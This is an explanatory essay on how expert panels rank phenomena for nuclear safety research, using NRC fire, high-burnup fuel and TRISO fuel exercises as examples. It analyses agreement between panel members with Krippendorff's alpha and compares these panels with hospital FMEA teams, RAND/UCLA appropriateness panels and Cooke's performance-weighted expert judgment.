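The dispute over smoke detectors shows how a panel uses the literature to assign a knowledge rating. At the first meeting, two investigators told the panellists about their programme, which tested fire models against experiments. The panellists also received recommended readings between meetings. They then studied each fire scenario and listed the phenomena a model would have to predict.

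The panelists readily agreed that detection was important in most scenarios, since the alarm prompts the operators and fire brigade to respond. Existing models could predict how smoke travels to a detector. The panelists disagreed about the next step, predicting when the alarm will sound from the concentration of smoke at the detector.

Some panellists considered the state of knowledge adequate, citing correlations in the handbooks of the Society of Fire Protection Engineers and the National Fire Protection Association. Others replied that these correlations did not reflect how smoke detectors behave, and so were unreliable for some fires, including slow-starting ones. Everyone accepted the existing methods for a substantial fire beneath a flat, mostly unobstructed ceiling. However, several scenarios involved obstructions that would disturb the rising smoke, and the sceptics thought knowledge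 of these conditions was medium at best and arguably low.

The panel disagreed less about incipient detection systems, which sample the air for products that a fire releases before flames appear. It agreed that existing models could not predict these systems' response, because most fire models start with open flames. Both incipient detection and detection in congested spaces appeared in Level 1. A rating of medium instead of low would have moved detection in congested spaces to Level 2 and out of the main discussion.

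The evidence behind this decision is rather thin. In their account of the dispute, Olivier and Nowlen name the two handbooks but no experiment in which the correlations had failed. The sceptics had a plausible physical argument, and the burden of proof arguably lay with anyone who wanted to use the correlations in a crowded room. The procedure asked the panellists for ratings and reasons, but did not require them to cite a test for each rating.

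Disagreement about knowledge is also harder to reconstruct than disagreement about importance. Panellists rated importance individually, and the report identifies them by the codes P1 to P7. They rated knowledge as a group, and dissent appears in a notes column in the tables. Experts from outside the panel attended the meetings and answered questions, and the panellists reviewed the draft report. The procedure did not include a second group to re-rate the phenomena or check the evidence.

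### Can a panel judge the importance of something it does not understand?

The 2001 panel mixed together the questions of how well an input's value is known and how well its effect is known. Specialists who are unsure only about the value can still judge how sensitive the result is to the input, and so how important it is, but those who are unsure about the effect do not know the sensitivity.

In the invented example of gap heat flow, an uncertainty of 30% contributed about 120 °C to the uncertainty in peak temperature. Suppose instead that experts know only that each 1% of error shifts the peak temperature by between 0.5 and 8 °C. The contribution could then be anywhere from 15 to 240 °C. Readers would not see this range if the panel voted "medium", but a vote of "uncertain" would at least show them that the panel could not tell.

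The 2001 panel's instructions made the two ratings still harder to separate. For plant and fuel rod calculations, members generally asked whether the code's result was sensitive to the phenomenon, and were to rate it "high" if it was. But a code that leaves out a phenomenon shows no sensitivity to it. The experts could correct for this from experience, though they would have the least experience with phenomena that nobody understood.

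Ignorance inflated importance ratings on early panels, but it could also lower them, as the fire panel's treatment of sprinklers suggests. The panellists concluded that sprinklers would not work on a high-pressure spray of burning oil, so they gave low importance to everything about sprinkler activation and effectiveness for that fire. They were less sure about a large pool of burning oil, and rated the sprinklers' ability to put it out as highly important and poorly understood. They may well have been right about the spray fire, but they also considered models of how water droplets interact with a fire relatively primitive. Their firm belief on this poorly understood subject was enough to remove the spray-fire sprinkler questions from the research list.

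Votes from 2001 give slight evidence about which error was more common. In the last thirteen entries for fuel relocation tests, phenomena rated more important also tended to be rated better understood, with a correlation of about 0.65 between the importance and knowledge ratios. The four entries with importance ratios above 75 have an average knowledge ratio of 57, while the three with importance ratios below 40 average 39. If ignorance inflated importance, the least understood phenomena should tend to be rated most important.

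This is weak evidence, since each rating came from only three to five voters. The separate knowledge scale may have worked as intended, or researchers may have studied the subjects they already thought important. Members may also have been reluctant to call unfamiliar phenomena important. That would be the most troublesome explanation, because a phenomenon rated low on both scales attracts no research that could correct either rating.

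### Experts rating their own field

Many of the 22 members of the 2001 panel were working on high-burnup fuel, so they were well placed to know which data existed but also had a stake in the ratings. Rating a subject as poorly known strengthens the case for funding research on it, and researchers who have spent years developing a model may be inclined to rate its subject as well known. Outsiders would have fewer such interests, but they are hard to find in a small field. Olivier and Nowlen noted that very few people worldwide specialise in fire modelling for nuclear plants. Only four of their seven panellists had applied fire models to such plants.

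Some tables also make a lack of evidence look like a finding. The NRC's 2001 panel rated fuel at a burnup of 62 gigawatt-days per tonne and then considered whether the importance ratings would change at 75. The panel acknowledged having very few data near 75. In the table on separate-effect tests, however, an "N" for "no" meant only that nobody had voted "yes". All thirteen relocation entries have an "N" for higher burnup. A reader could take this as a judgment that the higher burnup made no difference, when some members may just have had no basis for an opinion.

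An effect that nobody has noticed gets no rating, not even "unknown", because it has no row in the table. Systematic searches can reduce omissions. The Fukushima project divided the plant into 16 subsystems, such as the core and the lower head of the reactor vessel, and looked for phenomena in each. This helps a panel consider whether a familiar process might occur in a place it would otherwise overlook. But the project drew its list from all currently available knowledge, including expert opinion, and such a search cannot find a mechanism that nobody yet knows. The panel's understanding of the accident may therefore be incomplete even if every rating in the table is "known".

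Supporters of the method can reply that written reasons and literature reviews make the ratings easier to challenge. In its exercise on coated-particle fuel for gas-cooled reactors, the NRC published each panel member's importance and knowledge ratings with the reasons for them. Before the 2024 exercise on fuel dispersal, the agency's staff reviewed the research in *Interpretation of Research on Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, and Dispersal at High Burnup* (Bales, Chung and colleagues, 2021). Panel members then rated the phenomena individually before meeting to consolidate the results (King, 2024, *Summary of the December 4 to 7, 2023, Phenomenon Identification and Ranking*).

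The reply has some merit, because written reasons have led to at least one correction. NRC staff could dispute the low vote on alloy type in 2001 because the voter had given a reason. The Fukushima project also consulted outsiders. It had a preliminary table by July 2012 and then held eight meetings with a committee of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan to improve it.

However, an opportunity to object does not guarantee that anyone will examine the ratings. The agenda in NRC's *Reactor Fuels* (2001) shows that an advisory subcommittee discussed the high-burnup exercise in April 2001, several months before publication. The 2024 panel met in public, but nobody from the public commented at the December meeting. *Summary of the February 26 to 27, 2024, Phenomenon Identification and Ranking* (King, 2024) records four comments at the February meeting, mostly questions about matters such as hydrogen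 and control rod drives. By March, the panel's outstanding comments on its draft were mostly editorial, and the members then approved their own report (Delosreyes, 2024, *Summary of the March 21, 2024, Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Table Panel*). None of the three meeting summaries records a public challenge to a particular knowledge rating. The literature review was not fully separate from the exercise either, because one of its four authors, James Corson, was one of the NRC's two project managers for the panel.

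Written reasons are most useful when they state the limits of the evidence. A panel could require every "known" rating to name the supporting tests and the range of conditions they covered. Under this rule, the imaginary experts of 1978 would have had to record the highest burnup their tests covered. They still would not have foreseen faster corrosion at high burnup, but anyone who later proposed a higher burnup could have seen that the rating did not extend that far.

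## How well do panel members, and separate panels, agree?

To measure agreement within a panel, a reader needs each member's ratings. The 2001 fuel panel published only vote counts, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TRISO-Coated Particle Fuel Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)* (2004) gives every member's ratings and reasons. TRISO fuel, intended for gas-cooled reactors, is made of particles about 1 mm across, each with a uranium kernel inside ceramic coatings. A porous carbon buffer surrounds the kernel and collects the gases it gives off. Around the buffer, a layer of silicon carbide lies between two layers of dense carbon. The silicon carbide is the main barrier to the escape of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms. Manufacturers press thousands of particles into a fuel element, a sphere or cylinder made mostly of carbon.

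The panel had three members, each from a national laboratory: David Petti of Idaho, Robert Morris of Oak Ridge and Dana Powers of Sandia. They rated 327 phenomena in six tables, and their figure of merit was the release of fission products from the fuel. The members prepared most of their ratings and reasons separately and then discussed them in meetings, so the published disagreements are those that remained after discussion.

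### Agreement on fourteen phenomena

One table covers a heatup accident, in which a pipe breaks, the reactor loses its pressurised helium and the fuel slowly gets hotter. All the importance ratings for two of the coatings are listed below.

| Layer | Phenomenon | Petti | Morris | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer carbon | Diffusion of gases through pores | High | High | High |
| | Diffusion through the solid | High | High | Medium |
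| | Oxidation | Low | Low | Low |
| | Stress | Low | Medium | Medium |
| | Trapping between graphite sheets | Medium | Low | Low |
| | Trapping on defects | Medium | Low | Low |
| | Cracking | High | High | High |
| Buffer | Diffusion of gases through pores | High | High | High |
| | Diffusion through the solid | High | High | Low |
| | Response to kernel swelling | Low | Low | Medium |
| | Maximum uptake of gaseous fission products | Low | Low | Low |
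| | Oxidation | High | Low | High |
| | Temperature gradient | Low | Low | High |
| | Shrinkage | Low | Low | Low |

All three members gave the same rating to 6 of the 14 phenomena, or 43%. When the members are compared two at a time, 26 of the 42 comparisons match, or 62%. Randomly shuffling the 42 ratings among the phenomena would still produce matches in about 38% of comparisons, on average. Percentage agreement also treats a split between "high" and "low" as no worse than a split between "high" and "medium".

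Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement named after Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for both problems. The formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the members agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than shuffled ratings would. It can be negative if they disagree more than that.

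The calculation needs a distance between ratings. "Low", "medium" and "high" have an order, but nobody has said how far apart they are. The ordinal version of alpha takes the distance from the ratings themselves. It adds half the ratings in each of the two categories to all the ratings in any category between them, and squares the total. The sample has 20 low ratings, 6 medium and 16 high, so the squared distances are:

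- Low to medium: (10 + 3)² = 169
- Medium to high: (3 + 8)² = 121
- Low to high: (10 + 6 + 8)² = 576

Of the 42 comparisons between members, 8 pair a low rating with a medium one, 2 pair medium with high, and 6 pair low with high. The average squared distance is

*D*ₒ = (8 × 169 + 2 × 121 + 6 × 576)/42 ≈ 120.

For the expected disagreement, pair every one of the 42 ratings with every other, whichever phenomenon it belongs to. That gives 861 pairs, with an average of

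*D*ₑ = (120 × 169 + 96 × 121 + 320 × 576)/861 ≈ 251.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 120/251, or about 0.52. This figure is this reference's own calculation from a small sample, and a single rating can change it considerably. If Powers had rated the buffer's temperature gradient "low", alpha would have been 0.62.

The same calculation for all 46 phenomena in the heatup table gives 0.63, using the ratings for uranium dioxide fuel where Petti rated two fuels separately. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. He had in mind people sorting texts into categories, which is arguably easier than judging an accident, so the panel's lower score is understandable. But it is too low to treat one member's ratings as a substitute for another's.

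Agreement also varied between pairs of panel members. Petti and Morris matched on 36 of the 46 phenomena. Powers rated 45 phenomena and matched Petti on 26 and Morris on 25.

The published ratings contain at least one apparent error. The summary table lists Petti's rating for diffusion through the solid part of the fuel element as "medium", but Petti's detailed submission lists it as "high". Using "high" instead changes alpha by less than 0.01.

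### How the number of voters affects unanimity

The NRC drew attention to 110 phenomena that every member had rated "high". These included 22 from the manufacturing table, which Powers had declined to complete for lack of experience. The two remaining members agreed on a "high" rating for 63% of the manufacturing items, whereas all three members did so for only 27% to 37% of the items in each of the other tables.

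The NRC suggested that, for manufacturing, the panel might have listed only important items. A simpler reason for part of the difference is that two people agree more easily than three. In the heatup table, leaving out Powers's ratings would raise the number of unanimous "high" ratings from 17 to 23. Comparing the tables by counting unanimous ratings therefore tends to overstate the importance of items rated by the fewest people.

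Members disagreed most on phenomena that one rated "high" and another "low". The analysis lists 45 of these in the five tables with three voters, but a recount gives 51, or about one in six. The analysis omits, for example, oxidation of the silicon carbide after air enters the reactor, which Petti and Morris rated "high" and Powers "low".

### Did they disagree about the physics or about the question?

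The NRC published the panel members' reasons in full, and they show that some of the widest splits involved little disagreement about physics. On diffusion through the solid part of the buffer, Petti and Morris voted "high" and Powers "low". Morris explained that the buffer was mostly empty space and "is not expected to offer resistance to transport". Petti noted that existing models assumed rapid transport through it. Powers thought that fission products would cross such a porous layer mainly as gas, so diffusion through the solid would add little.

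None of the three expected the buffer to hold much back. Morris seems to have rated how easily fission products get through it, while Powers rated how much this mechanism contributes. The panel's definition concerned influence on the release, so Morris's reason arguably supports a lower rating than "high".

The panel members split over oxidation of the buffer largely because they differed on whether to count the effects of carbon monoxide under that entry. Oxygen from the kernel reacts with the buffer to form carbon monoxide, which raises the pressure inside the particle. Petti and Powers rated the oxidation "high" for that reason. Morris rated it "low" because the buffer has no structural function and because other entries already dealt with carbon monoxide. All three voted "high" on the pressure of carbon monoxide on the inner carbon layer for uranium dioxide fuel. A reader who saw only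 the oxidation ratings would think the members seriously disagreed about a process on which they broadly agreed.

Poor wording caused at least one other difference. The panel voted on the diffusion of "heavy metals" through the silicon carbide, but its definition of this phenomenon only repeated the term. Powers wrote that it was "not entirely clear what is meant". The term might refer to uranium and plutonium or to a much larger set of elements. Powers voted "medium", while Petti and Morris voted "low". Petti's reason was that no heating test had shown the effect.

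Other disagreements were about physics. Palladium, a fission product, can attack the silicon carbide layer. Petti rated this "high" because palladium forms compounds with silicon and because plutonium fission yields about 25 times as much palladium as uranium fission. Plutonium builds up in the fuel as burnup rises, so the problem should be worse in the high-burnup fuel that designers were proposing. Powers rated the attack "low" because too little palladium was likely to reach the layer, unless some irregularity in the particle concentrated it in one place. An experiment that measured how much palladium reaches the layer and how deeply it penetrates could help settle this.

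Even here, members could read the question differently. Morris also voted "high", but reasoned that most of the corrosion happens during normal operation and weakens the particle before the accident begins. A member who agreed with Morris about all of the physics but counted only damage done during the accident could vote lower.

Members could also agree for different reasons. Morris and Powers both rated the trapping of fission products on defects in the outer carbon layer "low". Powers argued that the heat of the accident would repair the defects and release whatever they held. Morris observed that models generally did not include such detail and that uncertainties in the data would probably outweigh the effect. Petti, who voted "medium", thought that trapping could matter if the defects survived the heat. Evidence that they survive would undermine Powers's vote but have little effect on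 Morris's.

The dispute over the buffer's temperature gradient is harder to classify. Petti and Morris voted "low" because temperature differences across the particle are small once the reactor has shut down. Powers did not dispute their size, but voted "high" because gradients can affect the diffusion of mixed gases "in unexpected ways", and rated knowledge of the effect 2 out of 9. His vote may be a sound warning about neglected physics, but it also resembles the habit that the separate knowledge rating was supposed to discourage, of calling a phenomenon important because it is poorly understood.

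### One disagreement counted five times

The heatup table had entries for diffusion through the solid in the fuel element and in each part of the particle. Five of these entries were for regions outside the kernel. Morris rated all five "high", while Powers rated four "medium" and one "low".

Most of these votes reflected the same difference of opinion. Petti and Morris were thinking of metals such as caesium and silver, which can diffuse through the solid layers at high temperatures. Powers compared the mechanisms and expected diffusion through pores to dominate for most fission products, with silver a notable exception. The figure of merit was the release of fission products, with no particular ones specified. Rating gases and metals separately might have removed part of the disagreement and made the remaining question, how the metals escape, clearer.

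Repeated questions also affect the statistics. Alpha treats the 14 phenomena in the sample as separate questions, but two concern diffusion through the solid and two concern trapping, so the sample provides less evidence about agreement than 14 separate questions would.

In a long footnote, one member, whom the NRC did not name, complained that the tables followed the geometry of the particle at the expense of the phenomena and repeated the same questions for very similar layers. Yet the single entry for gas diffusion combined different processes that would require different measurements. So a table can repeat one question several times and still not separate the points on which experts differ.

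### What counted as known

The members disagreed more consistently about knowledge. They rated it from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 meant "unknown" and 7 to 9 meant "known". For the 14 phenomena in the sample, at fuel temperatures up to 1600 °C, Petti's ratings averaged 5.5, Morris's 5.9 and Powers's 3.4. In the whole heatup table, the three members never chose the same knowledge category for a phenomenon they had all ranked "high" in importance.

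Their reasoning about silicon carbide explains much of the gap. For diffusion through solid silicon carbide, Petti gave a 7 and Powers a 2. Petti relied on effective diffusion coefficients, which reproduce the overall rate of transport without identifying the mechanism. He called them "less scientifically satisfying" than detailed models but thought they might be completely acceptable for safety analysis. Powers wanted data on the structure and impurities of the particular silicon carbide in the fuel, but those data did not exist.

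Petti and Powers were describing roughly the same state of the evidence, but Petti asked whether it was good enough to calculate a release, and Powers asked whether it was good enough to predict one from the material's properties. The panel defined its categories as percentages of "complete knowledge and understanding" without specifying which standard to use. Petti's standard is probably more useful for an old fuel with many test results, but Powers's doubts matter more for a new fuel from a different factory, because a coefficient fitted to the old fuel may not work for the new one.

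### The same experts on a different accident

Knowing how much one panel's ratings change when only the accident changes helps in comparing two panels. The 2004 exercise provides a measure of this change, because the same members also rated the same 14 phenomena for an accident in which water vapour enters the reactor after the loss of pressure.

Powers gave 12 of the 14 phenomena the same rating for both accidents, Morris 8 and Petti 6. That makes 26 matches out of 42, the same number as between different members rating the heatup accident, so in this small sample ratings differed as often between accidents as between experts.

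Some of the changes were clearly right. All three members raised their rating for oxidation of the outer carbon layer from "low" to "high", since water vapour attacks carbon and helium does not. Other changes depended more on the individual member. Petti lowered his ratings for both kinds of diffusion in the buffer from "high" to "low", while Morris and Powers did not change theirs.

When air enters instead of water, 37 of the 42 ratings are the same. The two accidents have much in common, but many of the knowledge ratings are also identical, which suggests that the members may have used one table as the starting point for the next. Repeated ratings are weak evidence of reliability if the expert can see the earlier answers.

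### The 2007 panel

Three years later, the NRC convened another panel on fission products as part of the exercise for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant. Morris chaired it, and Petti and Powers were members again. The newcomers were M. Kissane of IRSN, the French institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, and R. Wichner, a consultant. Three of the five members had already rated fission-product release for the NRC, so agreement between the panels could mean only that these three had not changed their minds.

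The panels also answered different questions, as the fission-product volume of the exercise that Ball and Fisher reported makes clear.

| | 2004 panel | 2007 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Fission products inside the particle and fuel element | Fission products on their way from the particle surface to the environment |
| Figure of merit | Release from the fuel | Chiefly release into and out of the confinement building |
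| Main accidents | Heatup, power surge, entry of water, entry of air | Loss of forced cooling, with and without loss of pressure |
| Ratings | Importance and knowledge | Importance, knowledge and the status of models |

The overlap between the tables is therefore narrow. Most of the 46 entries in the 2004 heatup table concern processes inside the particle, whereas the 2007 pathways begin at the particle's surface. The closest counterparts are the 2004 entries on the fuel element, since the later panel also rated how carbon and graphite hold back fission products. In 2004, all three members gave a "high" rating to the fuel element's irradiation history and to the chemical form of the metals passing through it. They disagreed on both entries for diffusion, and this is true for either version of Petti's rating of diffusion through the solid.

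Even for these entries, two panels can give different ratings without disagreeing about the physics. Suppose the fuel element holds back half of the caesium that leaves the particles, and the reactor circuit and building then hold back 99% of the rest. If the fuel element held back nothing, the release would double under either figure of merit. But a panel looking at the whole route might still rate the fuel element only "medium", because the circuit and building together could change the release by a factor of 100.

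It is safer to compare the exercises by topic. Both panels identified the entry of air or water as a subject that might need more research. In 2004, the air table had 25 unanimous "high" ratings, the most of any table, and two of the three members generally rated knowledge of how air attacks the fuel as low or middling. In 2007, transport during an unmitigated air or water accident was among the most significant subjects. Both panels also considered conditions before the accident important, citing irradiation history in 2004 and the release of fission products during normal operation in 2007. Transport into the confinement building was another leading subject in 2007, but it was outside the 2004 panel's scope.

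The match on air and water is less impressive than it looks. One reason is the shared members. Another is that the air table had more unanimous "high" ratings partly because it was longer. Such ratings made up 32% of its 77 entries, compared with 37% of the 46 entries in the heatup table.

Agreement between the panels would also be hard to judge because they drew up their shortlists by different rules. The main list in 2004 contained phenomena that every member had rated "high". One of the 2007 lists contained items with at least one rating of high importance and low knowledge. Suppose the 2007 rule is applied to the 2004 heatup table, counting a phenomenon if the same member rated its importance "high" and its knowledge from 1 to 3. Thirteen phenomena qualify, all because of Powers's ratings. None would qualify if all three members had to give such ratings.

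The 2007 panel reported that its members had generally converged on most issues, although their different approaches to the physics still influenced their answers. The table went through two rounds and was extensively reorganised between meetings. Agreement reached by discussion does not show how close the members' opinions were at the start, or whether five other experts would have produced the same table.

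### What an independent replication would add

A proper test would give two panels the same plant, accident, figure of merit, list of phenomena and scales. The panels would have no members in common and no contact, and each member would rate the phenomena privately before any discussion. Ideally, the members would also come from different laboratories, since colleagues may share habits as well as data.

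The 2004 and 2007 panels fall well short of this. The 1989 study of a production reactor comes closer, but its three panels had some contact and then merged their results. The two working groups that differed over fuel relocation in 2001 belonged to a single panel. None of these exercises can show how often an independent panel would put the same phenomena on its research list.

Peer review is only a partial substitute for a separate panel, because reviewers who have read the three panel members' ratings and reasons are not making an independent judgment. The NRC planned to send the 2004 tables to international experts and asked them to pay particular attention to phenomena whose ratings ranged from "high" to "low". This was a sensible use of their time, but it directed less attention to unanimous ratings, where an error shared by all three members would be hardest to notice.

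From the 2004 exercise, the NRC concluded that three members were too few, because a two-to-one vote settles little. It recommended panels of about five to seven. A simple calculation suggests that larger panels would help only a little when the field is divided. Suppose 60% of specialists would rate a phenomenon "high" and the other 40% "medium", and that panels are drawn from them at random. A three-member panel would then have a majority for "high" about 65% of the time, and a seven-member panel about 71%. Two independent three-member panels would reach the same majority in only 54% of cases, and two seven-member panels in 59%.

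If 90% of specialists would rate a phenomenon "high", two panels of three would agree about 95% of the time. A second panel would therefore be most informative about contested phenomena, where a sponsor also most needs help. With only one panel, a sponsor can see that its three members disagreed, but cannot tell whether the field is evenly divided or the panel happened to include one unusual member.

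These percentages are only illustrative, because real panels are not drawn at random and their members talk to one another. Discussion would probably increase agreement within each panel, but it could reduce agreement between two panels if persuasive members led them to different conclusions.

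## What happens when expert panels in other fields are repeated or scored?

Health researchers have had separate panels answer the same question without conferring, a kind of replication that PIRTs lack. Researchers in several other fields have scored individual experts on questions with known answers.

### Two hospital teams and the same antibiotics

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which hospitals borrowed from the aerospace and car industries, closely resembles a PIRT. A team maps a process, lists the ways it could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team usually deals with the highest-scoring failures first. As in a PIRT, the members must list the failures before rating them, and they often settle the ratings by discussion.

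Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, recruited two teams in one English hospital trust to analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse. Both met four times for 90 minutes, with the same two facilitators and the same start and end points for the process. No member had taken part in an FMEA before.

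| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main steps in the process | 8 | 10 |
| Failures listed | 50 | 50 |
| Range of risk priority numbers | 12–168 | 32–576 |
| Total for all failures | 3,589 | 11,585 |
| Total for the 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Failures scoring 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

The teams mapped the process in much the same way but listed mostly different failures. Shebl gave the overlap as 17%, which is 17 shared failures out of 100 entries on the two lists combined. Each shared failure appears on both lists, so about a third of each team's list also appeared on the other's. Matching the failures took some judgment, because one team sometimes used two or three entries for what the other put in one.

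Team 2 also gave much higher scores. If the hospital had acted only on failures that scored at least 200, it would have done nothing on Team 1's advice. Acting on each team's top five failures instead would also have led to different actions, because the two lists had nothing in common. Team 1 was most worried about unclear or unmonitored changes to treatment, unread laboratory results and neglected kidney function. Team 2 was most worried about late doses, doses given at the wrong rate, and slow or inaccurate blood tests. Team 1 also identified late doses, but scored them 100, while Team 2 scored them 576.

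The two teams ranked the 17 shared failures differently, so their scores didn't differ only because Team 2 was harsher. The rank correlation between their published scores is only about 0.40, which is weak enough to be due to chance. For example, failure to get a doctor to write the prescription had the fourth-highest of Team 1's scores for these failures and the lowest of Team 2's.

The make-up of the teams may explain some of the differences. Team 2 had four pharmacists, and its map included two separate pharmacy reviews. Team 1 had a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. Shebl had assigned members according to when they could attend. With only two teams, it is impossible to separate the effect of members' professions from that of their individual personalities.

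Multiplying the scores also made the gap between the teams look larger. If one team scores 50% higher than another on each of the three scales, its risk priority numbers will be 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as high. When Shebl left out the detectability scores, the ratio between the teams' totals fell from 3.2 to 1.7. PIRT panels do not normally multiply their ratings, so they should be less prone to this problem.

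Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that the ranking of failures can depend on the scoring procedure. They suggested that consensus may be the best procedure because members can hear and resolve their disagreements. But both of Shebl's teams scored by consensus, and their scores still differed widely.

### What both teams missed

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two lists with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

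An incident database is a poor measure of how often things go wrong, since staff report only some of their errors. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have exaggerated, or the staff may have seen only a small part of the problem. But under-reporting can't explain why neither team listed omitted doses, because staff did report them. Comparing the two teams' lists would not have revealed this gap, since both lists had it, even though the teams agreed on little else.

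### Three panels with a fixed list

In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, doctors judge whether a procedure's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular kind of patient. The method is a modified form of the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Panel members privately rate a list of clinical scenarios from 1 to 9, see the others' ratings, discuss the scenarios and rate them again. An analyst uses the final ratings to classify the procedure in each scenario, for example as inappropriate or necessary.

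Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three panels for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three for hysterectomy. Each panel had nine members from several disciplines, chosen by stratified random sampling from lists of experts nominated by the specialist societies. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios independently.

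| Question | Agreement among the panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is coronary revascularisation inappropriate? | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Is coronary revascularisation necessary? | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70–88% | 0.51 |

Kappa, like the alpha statistic used earlier for the TRISO panel, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and *P*ₑ the proportion expected by chance. On whether revascularisation was inappropriate, the panels agreed about 95% of the time, but kappa was only 0.52. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 90%. That would happen if each panel called about 5% of the scenarios inappropriate, since two panels that picked their 5% at random would still agree on nearly all the rest.

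The same thing can happen with a research shortlist. Suppose two PIRT panels each shortlist 5 phenomena out of 100 and have only 2 in common. They disagree about 6 phenomena and agree about the other 94, so a report could truthfully put their agreement at 94%. But the sponsor spends money on the shortlist, and 3 of the 5 phenomena on it would depend on which panel had met.

Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning that one panel's criteria gave about twice the proportion that another's did. The proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20%. They concluded that the method could be useful for comparing populations but should not by itself direct the care of individual patients. If the same is true of PIRTs, a sponsor could trust the broad pattern of a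 table more than any single entry.

These panels agreed better than the hospital teams, probably in part because they started with the same list. Their scenarios also described specific kinds of patients, which left members less room to interpret them differently. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much each of these features helped. The study of the medical panels also cannot show how often independent panels would draw up the same list, a task the hospital teams did badly.

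### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The experiments described so far measured whether panels agree. Roger Cooke's classical model measures whether individual experts are right and gives the better ones more influence. Experts answer the sponsor's questions along with seed questions from their own field. They don't know the answers to the seed questions at the time, but the analyst does or soon will.

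For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert claims a 5% chance that the true value lies below the lowest number, a 45% chance that it lies in each of the two middle intervals, and a 5% chance that it lies above the highest number. The analyst then scores the answers in two ways.

Calibration, which Cooke also calls statistical accuracy, measures how well the true values fit those claims. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the proportions of the true values in the four intervals and *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the claimed probabilities, then for *N* questions the analyst calculates

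2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the data fit the expert's claims better.

Informativeness measures how narrow the expert's intervals are. Without it, an expert could score well by giving very wide ranges. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of the possible range that the four intervals cover, and all values in that range count as equally plausible beforehand, the score is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ), averaged over the questions. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight.

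In an invented example, three experts predict the percentage of cladding samples that will break in each of ten test series. The true values are 15, 35, 42, 46, 48, 52, 54, 57, 65 and 75. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three percentiles for every series, and the possible range is 0 to 100.

| Expert | Percentiles given | True values in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
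|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 56% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 42% |
| C | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% |

For expert B, the calibration formula gives 20 × (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 0.667), or about 6.2. A well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this high about 10% of the time, so B scores 0.10. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the three experts' distributions, with the weights in the last column.

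All three experts gave the same best guess, 50, so best guesses alone could not have distinguished them. Expert C had by far the narrowest intervals, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when only about one should have. The classical model therefore gives C almost no weight. In practice, the analyst also sets a minimum calibration score, chosen to give the combined forecast its best score, and experts who fall below it get no weight.

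The weights can be fragile with so few questions. If the second true value had been 41 instead of 35, it would have fallen inside B's range. A's and C's calibration scores would have stayed the same, but B's would have risen to 0.31 and B's weight to 69%, making B the most influential expert.

### Does weighting beat a simple average?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared weighting experts by their performance on seed questions with weighting them equally. They used 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to the spread of invasive carp. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies, but this test favors them because the same questions were used to set the weights and judge the results.

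Judging the forecasts on the questions the sponsor cared about would be fairer, but the answers to those rarely become known. Researchers instead use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Clemen, who first raised the issue, found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 older studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng extended the analysis to 28 studies and then 40, and found that the weighted forecasts performed worse on questions that had not been used to set the weights.

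Cooke disputes Lin and Cheng's figures. For a study of space debris, they gave the weighted forecast a score of 0.000006 and the unweighted one 0.13, even when they used the same questions to set and test the weights. Cooke and a colleague had published scores of 0.25 for the weighted forecast and 0.14 for the unweighted one, so the weighted forecast scored higher. Cooke also could not identify six of the 28 studies from the details that Lin and Cheng reported. But he acknowledges that some of the published scores came from old software that handled very low values crudely.

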